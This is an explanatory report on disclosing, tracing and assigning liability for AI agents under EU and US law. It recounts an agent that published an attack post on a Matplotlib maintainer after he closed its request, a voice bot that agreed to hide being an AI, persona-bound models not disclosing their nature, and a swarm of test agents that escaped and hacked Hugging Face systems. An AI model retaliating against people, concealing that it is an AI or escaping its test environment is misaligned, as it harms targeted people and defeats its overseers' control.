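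Providers don't have to disclose that a system is an AI if this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person. The Commission would limit this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". A coding tool available only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot does not, even though most people know that such chatbots exist. An agent writing to businesses is unlikely to qualify either, since language models write emails that look much like a person's.

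The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a provider with €20 million in turnover would face at most €600,000. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, national authorities will do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office is responsible where one company provides both the model and the agent built on it. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the authorities.

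### Naming the person for whom the agent acts

In the text approved in July, paragraph 31 of the guidelines requires agents to disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". Disclosing that person would answer Kgomo's question about who was responsible for the pitch from a self-declared AI.

But Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. It doesn't mention a person behind that system. A provider fined because its agent said only "I am an AI" would have a strong argument that it had complied with the Act. The Commission would reply that people can't decide how far to trust an agent without knowing who is responsible for it. That is a good reason to require agents to say for whom they act, but it is hard to interpret Article 50(1) as requiring this.

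Other EU rules already cover much of the gap for marketing. The ePrivacy Directive bans disguised senders, and the E-Commerce Directive requires that the person behind a commercial message be clearly identifiable. Paragraph 31 matters more for messages that aren't marketing, such as when an agent asks a restaurant for a table or a scientist for data.

How a provider can comply with the paragraph depends partly on how the agent sends messages. If the agent sends email through the provider's own tool, ordinary code can add the line "An AI agent sent this on behalf of", followed by the operator's name, to every message. The code adds the line even if the operator tells the model to leave it out. If the agent types into Gmail's web page instead, the provider has to either rely on the model to write the line or check the text before the agent clicks "send". If a provider doesn't know beforehand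 whether an agent will interact with a human, the Commission wants the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever contact with a human is reasonably likely, including contact with someone who works for a company.

The provider also needs to know the operator's real name. If the designer signed up as "Blue Fox Studio", the line would name Blue Fox Studio, and the recipient still wouldn't know who the designer is. The recipient also can't confirm that the named person sent the agent, since a fraudster's agent could name any well-known firm. Signed requests identify an agent to a website, but the reader of an email doesn't see them. The Commission suggests that agents could carry digital attestations in the EU's planned identity wallets. That could work for an operator who has such a wallet, but a Californian freelancer probably doesn't.

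Some people would extend labelling from messages to everything an agent does online. *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50 of the EU AI Act*, published by the research organisation GovAI, argues that another part of Article 50 probably requires labels on agents' web requests, including online payments, because these are AI outputs too. The Commission, however, excludes outputs that only machines exchange and process, and this exclusion would cover most payment requests. GovAI's argument is stronger for a product review or a vote in an online poll, because other people see the result and may take it for human opinion.

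| Rule | Who must disclose | When | Must they name the operator? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1001 | Person using the bot | If they would otherwise be deceiving someone to get a sale or a vote | No | Probably $2,500 per violation |
| California, AB 410 (not enacted) | Person using the bot | First contact, and when asked | No | $1,000 per violation |
| Utah | Business dealing with a consumer | When clearly asked; without being asked in some licensed work | No | $2,500 per violation |
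| Maine | Business dealing with a consumer | If a reasonable consumer might think it human | No | $10,000 per intentional violation |
| New York, AI companions | Companion's operator | At the start, then every three hours | No | $15,000 a day |
| EU, Article 50(1) | Provider | First interaction, unless obvious | Only in the guidelines | €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover |

### Whether agents disclose what they are

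The AI Agent Index, the broadest survey of what companies promise, found no documented practice of disclosing AI status by default for 21 of 30 agents. The researchers worked from public documents and correspondence with the companies and didn't test what the agents wrote to strangers. Some of the 21 may disclose without any documentation, and some of the other nine may not do what is documented. The survey also describes products at the end of 2025, before the EU rule applied.

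Tests of the underlying models show that disclosure depends heavily on the instructions. In *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs* (2025), Diep gave 16 openly available models professional roles, such as neurosurgeon or financial adviser, and asked how they had acquired their expertise. An honest answer would mention that they were AIs. Across 19,200 trials, the models disclosed this in roughly a third of first answers as a financial adviser, but in fewer than 4 per cent as a neurosurgeon. Disclosure rates ranged from less than 3 per cent for some models to more than 70 per cent for others, and larger models did not reliably disclose more often. When the instructions explicitly allowed the model to reveal that it was an AI, disclosure rose from about 24 to 66 per cent.

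Diep's results suggest that a model given a role tends to stay in it, which matters for the designer, whose agent wrote as an invented studio. They don't show that a model would lie if asked directly whether it was human, because Diep did not ask that. The models are also older than the ones in today's best agents, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

The Assembly committee cites a 2024 test in which WIRED set up a customer-service bot from Bland AI to make a mock call from a dermatology office. When asked, the bot agreed to hide from the patient that it was an AI. It backed down only when WIRED prompted it to think about its ethical standards. This is a single demonstration, but it supports AB 410's approach of making the person who uses the bot responsible for its answers.

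The iLands agents are a useful exception, since they mostly did disclose that they were AIs. Their appeals for money depended on it.

### Whether disclosure changes what people do

In 2019, disclosure seemed to make a large difference to how customers respond to a chatbot. In a field experiment reported in *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to a sales call from either a human worker or a chatbot with a synthetic voice. Chatbots that didn't say they were machines sold as much as skilled workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80 per cent. Customers became curt and thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it followed the same script.

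Sales fell less when the agent disclosed later in the call that it was an AI. Sellers therefore have a financial reason to delay, which explains why the EU requires disclosure by the first interaction.

A second study from that year found a similar effect when nothing was being sold. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had about 700 people play a repeated game in which both players do well if they cooperate, but each is tempted to cheat. Each person played with either a human or a bot, and the researchers told some the truth about their partner and misled the rest. Bots that people took for humans got more cooperation than real humans did, but they lost that advantage when people knew they were playing with a bot.

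More recent results are mixed. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. Nearly 95 per cent of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far people changed their minds.

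In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann found across 13 experiments that people trust someone less after learning that the person used AI for work. In one, clients trusted a graphic designer about 20 per cent less. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when the person disclosed it. So the designer would lose some clients by disclosing the agent, and could lose more if a recipient found out later.

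*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studied about 70,000 job applicants. Some were interviewed by a human recruiter and others by an AI voice agent that said it was an AI. About 5 per cent of those interviewed by the AI ended the call because they didn't want to talk to an AI. When applicants could choose, 78 per cent picked the AI. The study had no group that talked to an undisclosed AI, so it doesn't measure the effect of disclosure, but it suggests that the large drop in 2019 is not a fixed human reaction to machines.

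These results are compatible if a label affects whether people want to deal with a sender more than whether they accept an argument. The applicants wanted a job, so they had a reason to stay on the line, while Luo's customers got a sales call. The designer's recipients are closer to Luo's customers and have even less reason to be patient, since they had never dealt with the designer. But none of these experiments involved unsolicited emails to businesses, so predicting an 80 per cent drop for the designer's 400 recipients would be a guess.

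If 80 per cent of buyers walk away once they know they are talking to a machine, a seller who hides this is withholding a fact that matters to them. So although a disclosure rule would cost sellers those sales, the losses are also a reason to adopt it.

### The free-speech objection

EFF opposed the first version of SB 1001 because it threatened online anonymity and would have led platforms to take down lawful posts by humans. EFF helped get those provisions removed. Its underlying point, which Davis Wright Tremaine also describes, is that people use many bots to express themselves. For example, a poet whose bot pretends to be a lonely lighthouse keeper may not want it to say that it is a bot.

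EFF objected to AB 410 on similar grounds. It argued that a disclosure rule for all bots, rather than only deceptive ones, serves no significant interest and violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it.

The Assembly committee replied that a language model's output has a weaker connection to any human's speech than a conventional program's does. A program can only deliver its programmer's message if the programmer wrote every answer in advance, but nobody writes a language model's sentences in advance. The committee drew on Justice Barrett's 2024 opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, which raised the possibility that constitutional protection weakens as software makes more of the decisions. It also noted that a disclosure rule doesn't restrict what a bot can discuss, and that courts often review such rules less strictly than bans.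 But it conceded that some people shape a bot's output so closely that the speech is their own.

The committee has the better argument about sales messages. American courts have long let governments require factual disclosures in advertising. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell donors what share of past donations had gone to charity. But the Court added that a state could still require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals. "I am an AI" is much closer to the second disclosure. EFF's case is stronger for art and politics, where the speaker isn't selling anything and the pretence may be part of the message.

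Requiring an agent to name its operator raises a more serious problem. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court protected a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. Suppose a tenant uses an agent to email 50 neighbours about a landlord who ignores repairs. A label saying that an AI sent the message would not identify the tenant, but a rule like paragraph 31 would, and the landlord could respond by evicting them. An American version would be much less open to constitutional challenge if it covered only commercial messages, or if it let the agent give the name to a trusted third party instead of the recipient.

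### The objection that labels don't reduce volume

The iLands agents showed that an agent can disclose that it is an AI and still be a nuisance. Someone who gets 40 unwanted emails in a week may not care that all 40 were labeled as coming from an AI.

Disclosure may not reduce the volume of messages, because sending them can stay profitable even if sales fall sharply. Suppose one email in 400 wins a $200 job, so that each email brings in 50 cents on average and costs one cent to send. If disclosure reduces sales by 80 per cent, each email still brings in ten cents, ten times its cost. The sender has no reason to stop and may send five times as many to make up the difference. Disclosure alone would make the emails unprofitable only if it reduced sales by more than 98 per cent.

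Supporters of labels can reply that labels save recipients time. If a recipient needs a minute to work out that an email came from a machine and five seconds to delete one that is labelled at the top, a label on each of those 40 emails saves more than half an hour a week. A label in a standard format would also let mail software move the messages to a separate folder. The EU guidelines recommend standardised labels where available but don't require a standard format for Article 50(1). But a filter would give operators who want replies a reason to leave the label off.

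The objection is right about the number of messages, but it is a poor argument against labels, whose purpose is to help recipients decide how to treat the messages they get. Consent rules, sending limits and opt-outs deal with how many arrive.

### What the designer's agent had to disclose

Suppose that the agent sends the designer's 400 emails without disclosing that an AI wrote them, and gives only the studio's invented name when it speaks in its synthetic voice. Under SB 1001 the designer is probably not liable for the emails, because they may not count as "online" and the designer didn't intend to deceive anyone. The social media account is clearly online, but the false claim about the firm was not an attempt to sell anything. The answer would be different if the designer had told the agent to pose as a team of six with famous clients, and the agent had posted that claim to attract customers.

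The consumer laws in Utah and Maine don't protect the 360 American businesses, because they are not consumers. On the ten calls, the agent had no clear duty to say that it was an AI, but it did have to say whom it was calling for, because federal rules require calls with an artificial voice to state at the start which business is responsible.

The 40 German emails fall under Article 50(1), because a person at each business will read them and can reply. The duty belongs to the provider, which is plainly covered if it sells the agent in the EU. A provider that sells only in the United States could rely on the Commission's view that unforeseeable use in the EU doesn't by itself bring a foreign provider within the rule. That argument is weak for an agent that can email anyone in the world, but it would be stronger if the provider's terms forbade using the agent to contact people in Europe.

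The designer would owe the duty only as the agent's provider. The designer could be the provider if they built the agent from open-source parts and ran it under the studio's name, and the AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover Article 50.

Starting each email with "I am an AI agent writing for", followed by the designer's real name and trade, would have satisfied both parts of paragraph 31. The German emails would still have needed consent.

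The post about the firm could create a duty for the designer personally. Article 50(4) requires professional users to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Nobody reviewed this post. The designer could answer that one firm's unpaid bills are a private dispute, and that an American post about an American firm has little to do with the EU. Both arguments are reasonable, though the first is weaker if the post accuses the firm of cheating hundreds of freelancers.

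## Registering agents and tracing them to a responsible person

If an agent doesn't name its operator, the people it harms have to find that person some other way. In the best-known case so far, the victim made no progress until the operator came forward, and even then the operator gave no name. Proposals to make the search easier include identifiers for agents, logs, credentials and a government register. Most of them would work on an operator who uses a commercial provider and isn't hiding, but they would help much less in finding someone who runs a freely downloadable model on a home computer.

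### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun, which also went by MJ Rathbun, proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in Python. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who reviews proposed changes, closed the request. The account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him (Willison, 2026). The account belonged to an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model work unattended.

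Matplotlib requires a human to take part in new code contributions, Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He had also set this task aside for beginners, and had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to make the change. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that the agent searched his earlier contributions and built a story about his supposed hypocrisy. The agent's post of about 1,100 words accused him of "gatekeeping" and complained that he had "decided that AI agents aren’t welcome contributors", as quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent.

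Shambaugh could learn a good deal about the agent but almost nothing about its operator. Using a reader's method, he collected the account's public activity on GitHub. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours into this 59-hour stretch. That is good evidence that nobody was typing the commands, but it doesn't show whether someone had told the agent to retaliate. Another reader matched the profile picture to Mary Jane Rathbun, a crustacean zoologist who died in 1943. In one comment, the agent mentioned instructions from its operator but also said that it had deployed itself.

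Shambaugh then asked the operator to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred. He asked them to prove they ran the agent by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This test shows who controls an account without revealing a name.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for another six days. In a statement reproduced by Longterm Wiki (2026), the operator said they had told the agent to post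 often on the blog where the attack appeared, so that they could follow its work without getting messages.

### What a court can already uncover

In the United States, a person defamed by an anonymous account can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask for a subpoena, an order that makes a company hand over records. GitHub, for example, would normally have the account's email address and the network addresses it was used from. A second subpoena, to the email or internet company, may produce a name.

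Courts don't automatically order that an anonymous speaker be identified, because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech. In *Krinsky v. Doe 6* (2008), a company executive wanted to identify someone who had insulted her on a Yahoo message board. A California appeals court held that she first had to produce evidence of libel. It decided that the posts were crude opinion, not statements of fact, so the poster stayed anonymous.

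Shambaugh could have run into the same problem, because an accusation of gatekeeping is mostly opinion, and an opinion isn't libel however unfair it is. The firm in the designer's case has a stronger libel claim. The agent said the firm doesn't pay its freelancers, which is a statement of fact that the firm can disprove with bank records.

Each subpoena costs money, and it works only if the company kept the right records. A careful operator can also sign up through a network that hides their IP address. The proposals for agents are meant to ensure that tracing leads to a reliable name, or at least takes fewer steps.

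### An identifier for each agent

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier. They compare this to identifying a particular Boeing 747, which also leads to information about other 747s. An agent's identifier could link to its safety certifications, the party to investigate after an incident, and a contact who can shut it down. They consider identifiers most worthwhile for AI systems that could have a large effect, such as those that spend money or contact real people.

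Suppose each of the designer's 400 emails had carried an identifier from the provider. A recipient could have looked it up the day the email arrived, seen which company provided the agent, and sent a complaint, but wouldn't have seen the designer's name. The provider would have kept a private record linking the identifier to a customer and released it if a court ordered it to.

An identifier has to be hard to copy, or a dishonest operator could put someone else's on their agent. The signatures that services use to recognise agents could prevent this. The provider also has to keep a record of which customer ran which instance, because the designer could otherwise get a new identifier by restarting the agent.

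In their 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues treat identifiers as one part of *agent infrastructure*, meaning shared systems outside the agent that affect how it interacts with the world. Other parts would let people report incidents, separate agent traffic from human traffic, and reverse some of an agent's actions. Incident reporting might help a victim more than knowing who is responsible. If Shambaugh could have reported the agent to someone able to stop it, it might not have run for six more days. Reversing its actions would have been harder, because even if a host deletes a post, readers have already seen it.

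### Logs that providers and hosts keep

An identifier shows only which agent acted, so a log is needed to find out what it did. Several companies may each have part of that record. The model company can store the text that went into and came out of the model, and the agent's provider can store each command. The company that rents out the server knows who paid for it. These companies can search their own records for abuse at any time, but a victim will usually need a court order to see them.

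Logs could have led to Rathbun's operator even without an identifier. Switching providers kept each company from seeing the overall pattern, but if a commercial model wrote the attack, its provider's records would have contained the post's 1,100 words alongside a customer's account. Shambaugh would have had to identify that provider quickly, because some delete business customers' records after 30 days.

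In a July 2026 incident, the agents' provider was also their operator. Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, announced on 16 July that a swarm of agents had hacked into part of its systems. Five days later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment. The evaluation group METR later found that roughly 700 agents had carried out the attack and that more than 1,200 had used an unsanctioned message board. Counting agents this closely depends on detailed records, which a company is more likely to have for its own tests than for a customer's agent.

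Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, doubts that reliable records are available yet. A model's account of its own reasoning may not match what produced its behaviour, and when many agents interact it can be impossible to tell which one caused a bad outcome. These are serious problems for explaining why an agent did something, but a victim tracing a blog post needs to know only which customer's agent published it, and ordinary records can show that.

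Long-term logs are bad for privacy, because the logs of an agent that reads its operator's email will also include the operator's medical appointments and debts. For each public post or outgoing email, a provider could instead keep only the time, the customer's account number and a digest of the text. A victim who had a copy of the text could compute the same digest and ask a court to order a search for it. This would work only with an exact copy, since changing a single comma changes the digest.

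### Credentials that prove a person without naming them

*Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, describes how someone could prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. An issuer, perhaps a government office, checks that the applicant is real and has no other credential from that issuer. The person then uses the credential to create a different pseudonym at each service. A social network would always recognise the same person, but it couldn't match them to their account on a code-hosting site. The issuer couldn't see where they used the credential, even if it and the services pooled their records.

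A person could also use the credential to vouch for an agent, which would help a service limit how many agents each person runs. With a limit of five per person, Moltbook's roughly 17,000 owners could have run at most 85,000 agents instead of 1.5 million. The credential would also make a ban last, because the person couldn't return under a new name with the same credential.

But the credentials are designed so that nobody could look up the person's name. If Rathbun's operator had used one, GitHub could have kept them from coming back, but Shambaugh still wouldn't have known whom to sue. People could also rent out their credentials. At $20 each, 100 credentials would cost a spammer $2,000, although anyone who rented one out would risk losing their own access to the service when it banned the credential.

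### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a discussion draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. Davis Wright Tremaine describe the same main parts in the introduced bill as appear in the draft.

The June draft would give users of large online services a *right of delegation*. A user could appoint an agent to handle their interactions, purchases, posts and account settings "on the same terms as a user". A service counts as large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Such a service would have to offer an interface these agents can use, on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. If it runs its own agent, it would have to give competing agents equivalent access.

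Services would keep some control:

- They could turn away an agent whose provider hasn't registered, one that repeatedly facilitates fraud or malicious activity, or one whose user has withdrawn consent.
- They could charge for heavy use, if the fee is in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk. Senator Mark Warner's office's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* gives the example of an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour.
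- They could set security standards and refuse agents that fail them. They would have to explain each refusal to the provider and the FTC, and give the provider a chance to fix the problem. The draft tentatively allows 14 days for this. The FTC could overturn an arbitrary refusal.

Under these rules, Amazon couldn't exclude Perplexity's agent just because it came from a competitor, but Perplexity would have to register and use Amazon's interface. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't deal with an agent that controls the user's own browser, which is how Perplexity's agent works now.

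A provider would have to register with the FTC before any of its agents used such an interface. The FTC could let providers register by declaring that they meet its terms. The FTC or an approved certification body would evaluate each registration within 180 days. A person who runs an agent only for themselves also counts as a provider, so a hobbyist would have to register too.

The draft also gives agents duties of loyalty and care. An agent may not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm or go against the user's instructions. It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It may not use the user's data for advertising or pass its authority to another company's agent without specific permission. Providers must take reasonable measures to make sure their agents comply, and they can't use their terms of service to remove these duties.

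The FTC could deregister a provider that breaks these duties, or seek fines that count each affected user as a separate violation. At the current maximum of $53,088 per violation, a breach affecting 1,000 users could in theory cost about $53 million. The standards institute NIST would have 180 days to identify open protocols, or write model standards, for delegating permission to an agent, checking its registration, cancelling its access and keeping auditable records.

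The bill is a weak way to trace operators because the register would normally list the provider, not the customers who use its agents. Senator Mark Warner's office describes registration as protection against malicious apps that pose as helpful ones, such as the one Cambridge Analytica used. The office's July announcement, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), calls the list a registry "for trusted AI agents". The draft doesn't say that the public could search the register.

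Under the draft, an agent would have to keep real-time records of its actions and give them to the user, who could tell it to delete them. A firm that the agent had defamed would have no right to see them. The duty to avoid foreseeable harm also protects only the user. The designer's agent might have served the designer loyally even if it had sent 400 well-written emails to people who didn't want them.

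Davis Wright Tremaine finds two other large gaps in the bill, which doesn't specify when an agent legally binds its user or who bears the loss when the agent acts without authority. Under the June draft, a group of federal agencies would develop proposals on harm to businesses and the government from fraud, misuse and mistakes by agents, but the draft doesn't mention harm to private individuals like Shambaugh. The right of delegation belongs to someone who is already a user, so it is also unclear whether it covers opening a new account.

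Goodman thinks the registration scheme may assume a more independent FTC than now exists, because the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). An FTC under political pressure could be slow to approve a company the president dislikes, or quick to deregister it. Court appeals would help, but a small provider could go out of business while it waited.

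As far as the public record shows, the bill has not moved past the Senate Commerce Committee. The Senate's entry for it lists Warner as the only sponsor. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so unless both chambers pass the bill in the next few weeks, someone will have to introduce it again.

### Singapore and other governments

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit what their agents can do, give agents identities traceable to a responsible person or department, and decide in advance who is accountable. These steps would help a company find out which of its teams sent a bad email, but they don't give a recipient outside the company a register to search. The framework is also voluntary, so a freelancer can ignore it.

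The Singapore government also organised a meeting of AI safety researchers in May 2026. The resulting report, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), lists traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. It divides responsibility among developers, businesses that use agents, cloud companies and open-source projects, because none of them can make agents trustworthy alone. This is sensible engineering advice, but if no law requires a specific one of them to keep the record, each can assume that another is keeping it.

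Since 2017, China's Cybersecurity Law has required publishing and messaging services to collect users' real identities before giving them access. Users can still display a pseudonym, but the authorities can usually trace an account to a person, whether a human or an agent wrote the post. This is probably the most effective of these systems for finding an operator, but it is also the hardest on anonymous critics of the government.

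The EU AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring. It lists systems and their providers, not each running agent. An agent that writes sales emails wouldn't normally be in it.

### Open models on private machines

Shambaugh notes that safety measures at the large AI companies don't help with open models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. These models are certainly good enough to write an insulting blog post, since Bengio and colleagues estimate that they are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. An operator can remove their safeguards and use them without oversight.

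An agent's software can run on a home computer while its model runs on a company's servers. OpenClaw, for example, runs on the user's machine but can use commercial models such as Claude, according to Transformer's *Moltbook isn’t an AI zoo. It’s an unsecured AI biolab*. The model company then has a customer to bill and can keep a log of what the model wrote. If the model also runs at home, the only log may be on the operator's own disk.

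Even then, the agent needs an email address, an internet connection and somewhere to post. Services could demand an identifier from every agent, but an agent that passes as a human wouldn't need one. They could instead demand a personhood credential from every account, which would work whatever software ran the account. Everyone who uses the service would then need a credential, including people who have never run an agent.

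| Proposal | What it records | Who could look it up, and when | With an open model on a home computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | The agent that acted and its provider | Recipients, when the message arrives; a court could get the customer's name | Absent unless the operator adds one |
| Provider and host logs | Text, commands and the customer's account | The company at any time; others by court order while the log exists | Only the operator has the model's log |
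| Personhood credential | A separate pseudonym for each service | The service, from sign-up; nobody can look up a name | Still works, because it belongs to the account |
| AI AGENT Act register | Providers, including people who run their own agents | The FTC, and services when an agent asks for access | Only if the operator wants to use an official interface |

### The cost to anonymous speakers and small developers

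If registration takes $5,000 of legal and technical work, a provider with 100,000 customers pays five cents per customer, while a student with one agent pays the full $5,000. A simple declaration would cost much less, but someone would still have to review it. If 100,000 people registered their own agents and each review took half an hour, the FTC or its certifiers would need about 25 full-time employees for a year.

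Exempting people who run one agent for themselves would solve most of this problem, but it would also exempt Rathbun's operator. A limit based on activity seems better. For example, a small developer could send up to 20 messages a day without registering. The designer's agent would have exceeded that limit on its first morning, but an agent that published a single defamatory post would not.

The constitutional problem with requiring registration is harder. In *Watchtower v. Village of Stratton* (2002), the Supreme Court reviewed an Ohio village's rule that people get a permit before going door to door to promote a cause. The permit was free, but applicants had to give their names. The Court struck down the rule for religious and political visits, partly because it took away people's anonymity. The Court suggested that the village might have been able to defend a rule covering only commercial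 visits and requests for money.

An agent that writes to strangers is much like a person going door to door. A law requiring operators to register before their agents send sales pitches would have a fair chance of surviving a court challenge, but not if it also covered a tenant who uses an agent to write to neighbours about a landlord.

Goodman thinks the AI AGENT Act avoids the most serious free-speech arguments because it focuses on commerce. That is mostly right, but the June draft also covers social media posts. A person who wanted their agent to post political messages through an official interface would have to register first. They could still post by hand without registering, which makes the requirement easier to defend than the village's permit.

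### Names held in escrow

One compromise is to hold the operator's name in *escrow*, where a trusted third party keeps it and releases it only under set conditions. The recipient sees a number, and a court orders the name released after someone shows evidence of harm. To make leaks less likely, two organisations could each hold half of the key needed to read the name.

Supporters can say that online anonymity already works roughly like escrow, since a court can order a service to hand over a user's email or network address. Escrow would replace those clues with a verified name. It would also protect operators better than a public register, because a landlord or an angry stranger couldn't look them up.

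The objection is that everyone has to give their name before they speak, including the great majority who do no harm, and that the stored names become a target for hackers. From 2007, for example, South Korea required its larger websites to verify people's identities before letting them post, though users could still display a pseudonym. In 2011 hackers stole data on about 35 million users of two popular Korean sites, Nate and Cyworld. The next year the country's Constitutional Court struck down the law, finding little evidence that it had reduced illegal posts.

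How well a court-order requirement protects people depends on how carefully courts review requests. If judges unmask someone as soon as a complaint is filed, a company can sue just to learn a critic's name and then drop the case. The rule in *Krinsky* prevents much of this by requiring evidence first and giving the anonymous person a chance to object. An escrow law would need at least that much protection, and a way to handle requests from foreign governments.

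Escrow works well for commercial agents, whose operators already have to reveal who they are to get paid. It is a poor fit for political speech, because the existence of a list of names can keep people quiet. Adding it to personhood credentials would also defeat their guarantee that nobody can trace the user, since escrow allows a name to be released.

### How the firm could find the designer

The firm has one advantage that Shambaugh lacked, because the designer wants to get paid. The same invented studio name is on 400 emails offering design work, so the firm could find a business that received one by searching for the name or asking others in its trade. If that business asks for a contract and an invoice, the reply will probably contain a real name or a bank account.

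If that fails, the firm can file a John Doe lawsuit in California and subpoena the social media service. The service's records might lead to the agent's inbox and the designer's home IP address. If the inbox is from AgentMail, that company should have the email address the designer used to claim it. Otherwise, the firm needs the internet provider to match the IP address to a subscriber.

The firm could run out of time. Suppose the internet company keeps its address records for six months. If the firm discovers the post after four months and each of two subpoenas takes six weeks, the second will arrive a month too late. The firm's lawyer should immediately ask the companies to preserve their records. California also generally allows only one year to sue for libel.

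The designer has a right to object before the service reveals anything. But if only the agent reads the notice in the studio's mailbox, the designer could lose that chance without knowing that anyone had sued.

An identifier on the post would have let the firm go directly to the agent's provider with a single subpoena. The provider's log might also show what the designer had told the agent to do. A personhood credential would have let the social media service ban the designer permanently, but it wouldn't have told the firm who the designer was. The AI AGENT Act would have added little, because its register lists providers and the agent came in by filling in an ordinary form.

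## Who pays when an agent causes harm

Once the firm has traced the false post to the designer, it can sue. The designer is most likely to owe it money, but the firm has to show that leaving the agent unchecked was careless. A claim against the agent's provider is possible but harder, and American law almost completely protects the social media service from liability. The paid plan that the designer had forbidden is a different problem, because the designer lost the money and also chose to run the agent.

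Suppose the post cost the firm a $30,000 contract. The plan cost the designer $480.

### What the firm must prove against the designer

The obvious claim is *libel*. The firm must show that the post made a false statement of fact about it, that other people read the post, and that the designer was at fault. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled that states may not hold a speaker liable for defaming a private person unless the speaker was at fault, and California requires at least negligence. The firm has bank records to disprove the statement, and it can argue that the designer published the post by setting up software that posts without approval. The dispute would therefore mostly be about whether the designer was negligent.

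American courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, a test from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Skipping the precaution is negligent if its cost, *B*, is less than *pL*, where *p* is the chance of harm without the precaution and *L* is the size of the loss.

Suppose the agent publishes 360 posts a year and the designer needs a minute to read each one. Reading them all would take six hours and cost $300 at $50 an hour. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that an unread post will cost someone $30,000, the expected loss is $600. That is more than the cost of reading the posts, so the designer should have read them. If the chance is only 0.1 per cent, the expected loss is $30, so the designer was not negligent and the firm bears the full $30,000. Nobody has reliable figures for this risk, but it is hard to call it unforeseeable after an agent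 attacked a Matplotlib maintainer in February 2026.

An ordinary *negligence* claim would add little. The claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and caused harm as a result. California courts generally don't allow such claims for purely financial losses, as the state's highest court confirmed in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A negligence claim is more useful to someone whose files an agent has deleted.

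The firm might prefer *vicarious liability*, under which an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. The doctrine doesn't apply directly, because software is not an employee and can't commit a legal wrong. If a court applied it by analogy, the outcome would depend mainly on whether the post was part of the agent's work of finding clients. It probably was if the agent wrote it to make the studio look better than the firm. The designer could compare the agent to an independent contractor, since people usually aren't liable for a contractor's wrongs, but the comparison is weak because the victim of a careless contractor can sue the contractor, and the firm can't sue the agent.

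If the post also advertised the studio, the firm could try a claim under the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets businesses sue over advertising that misrepresents their commercial activities. The firm wouldn't have to prove that the designer was careless. State consumer protection laws are less useful to the firm because most protect buyers, and the firm bought nothing from the designer.

### The designer can't blame the agent

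In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the person suing may not argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule comes from AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 and reproduced in Public.law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The law defines AI broadly enough to cover any agent built on a language model. It applies to the designer as well as the provider, but only in civil cases.

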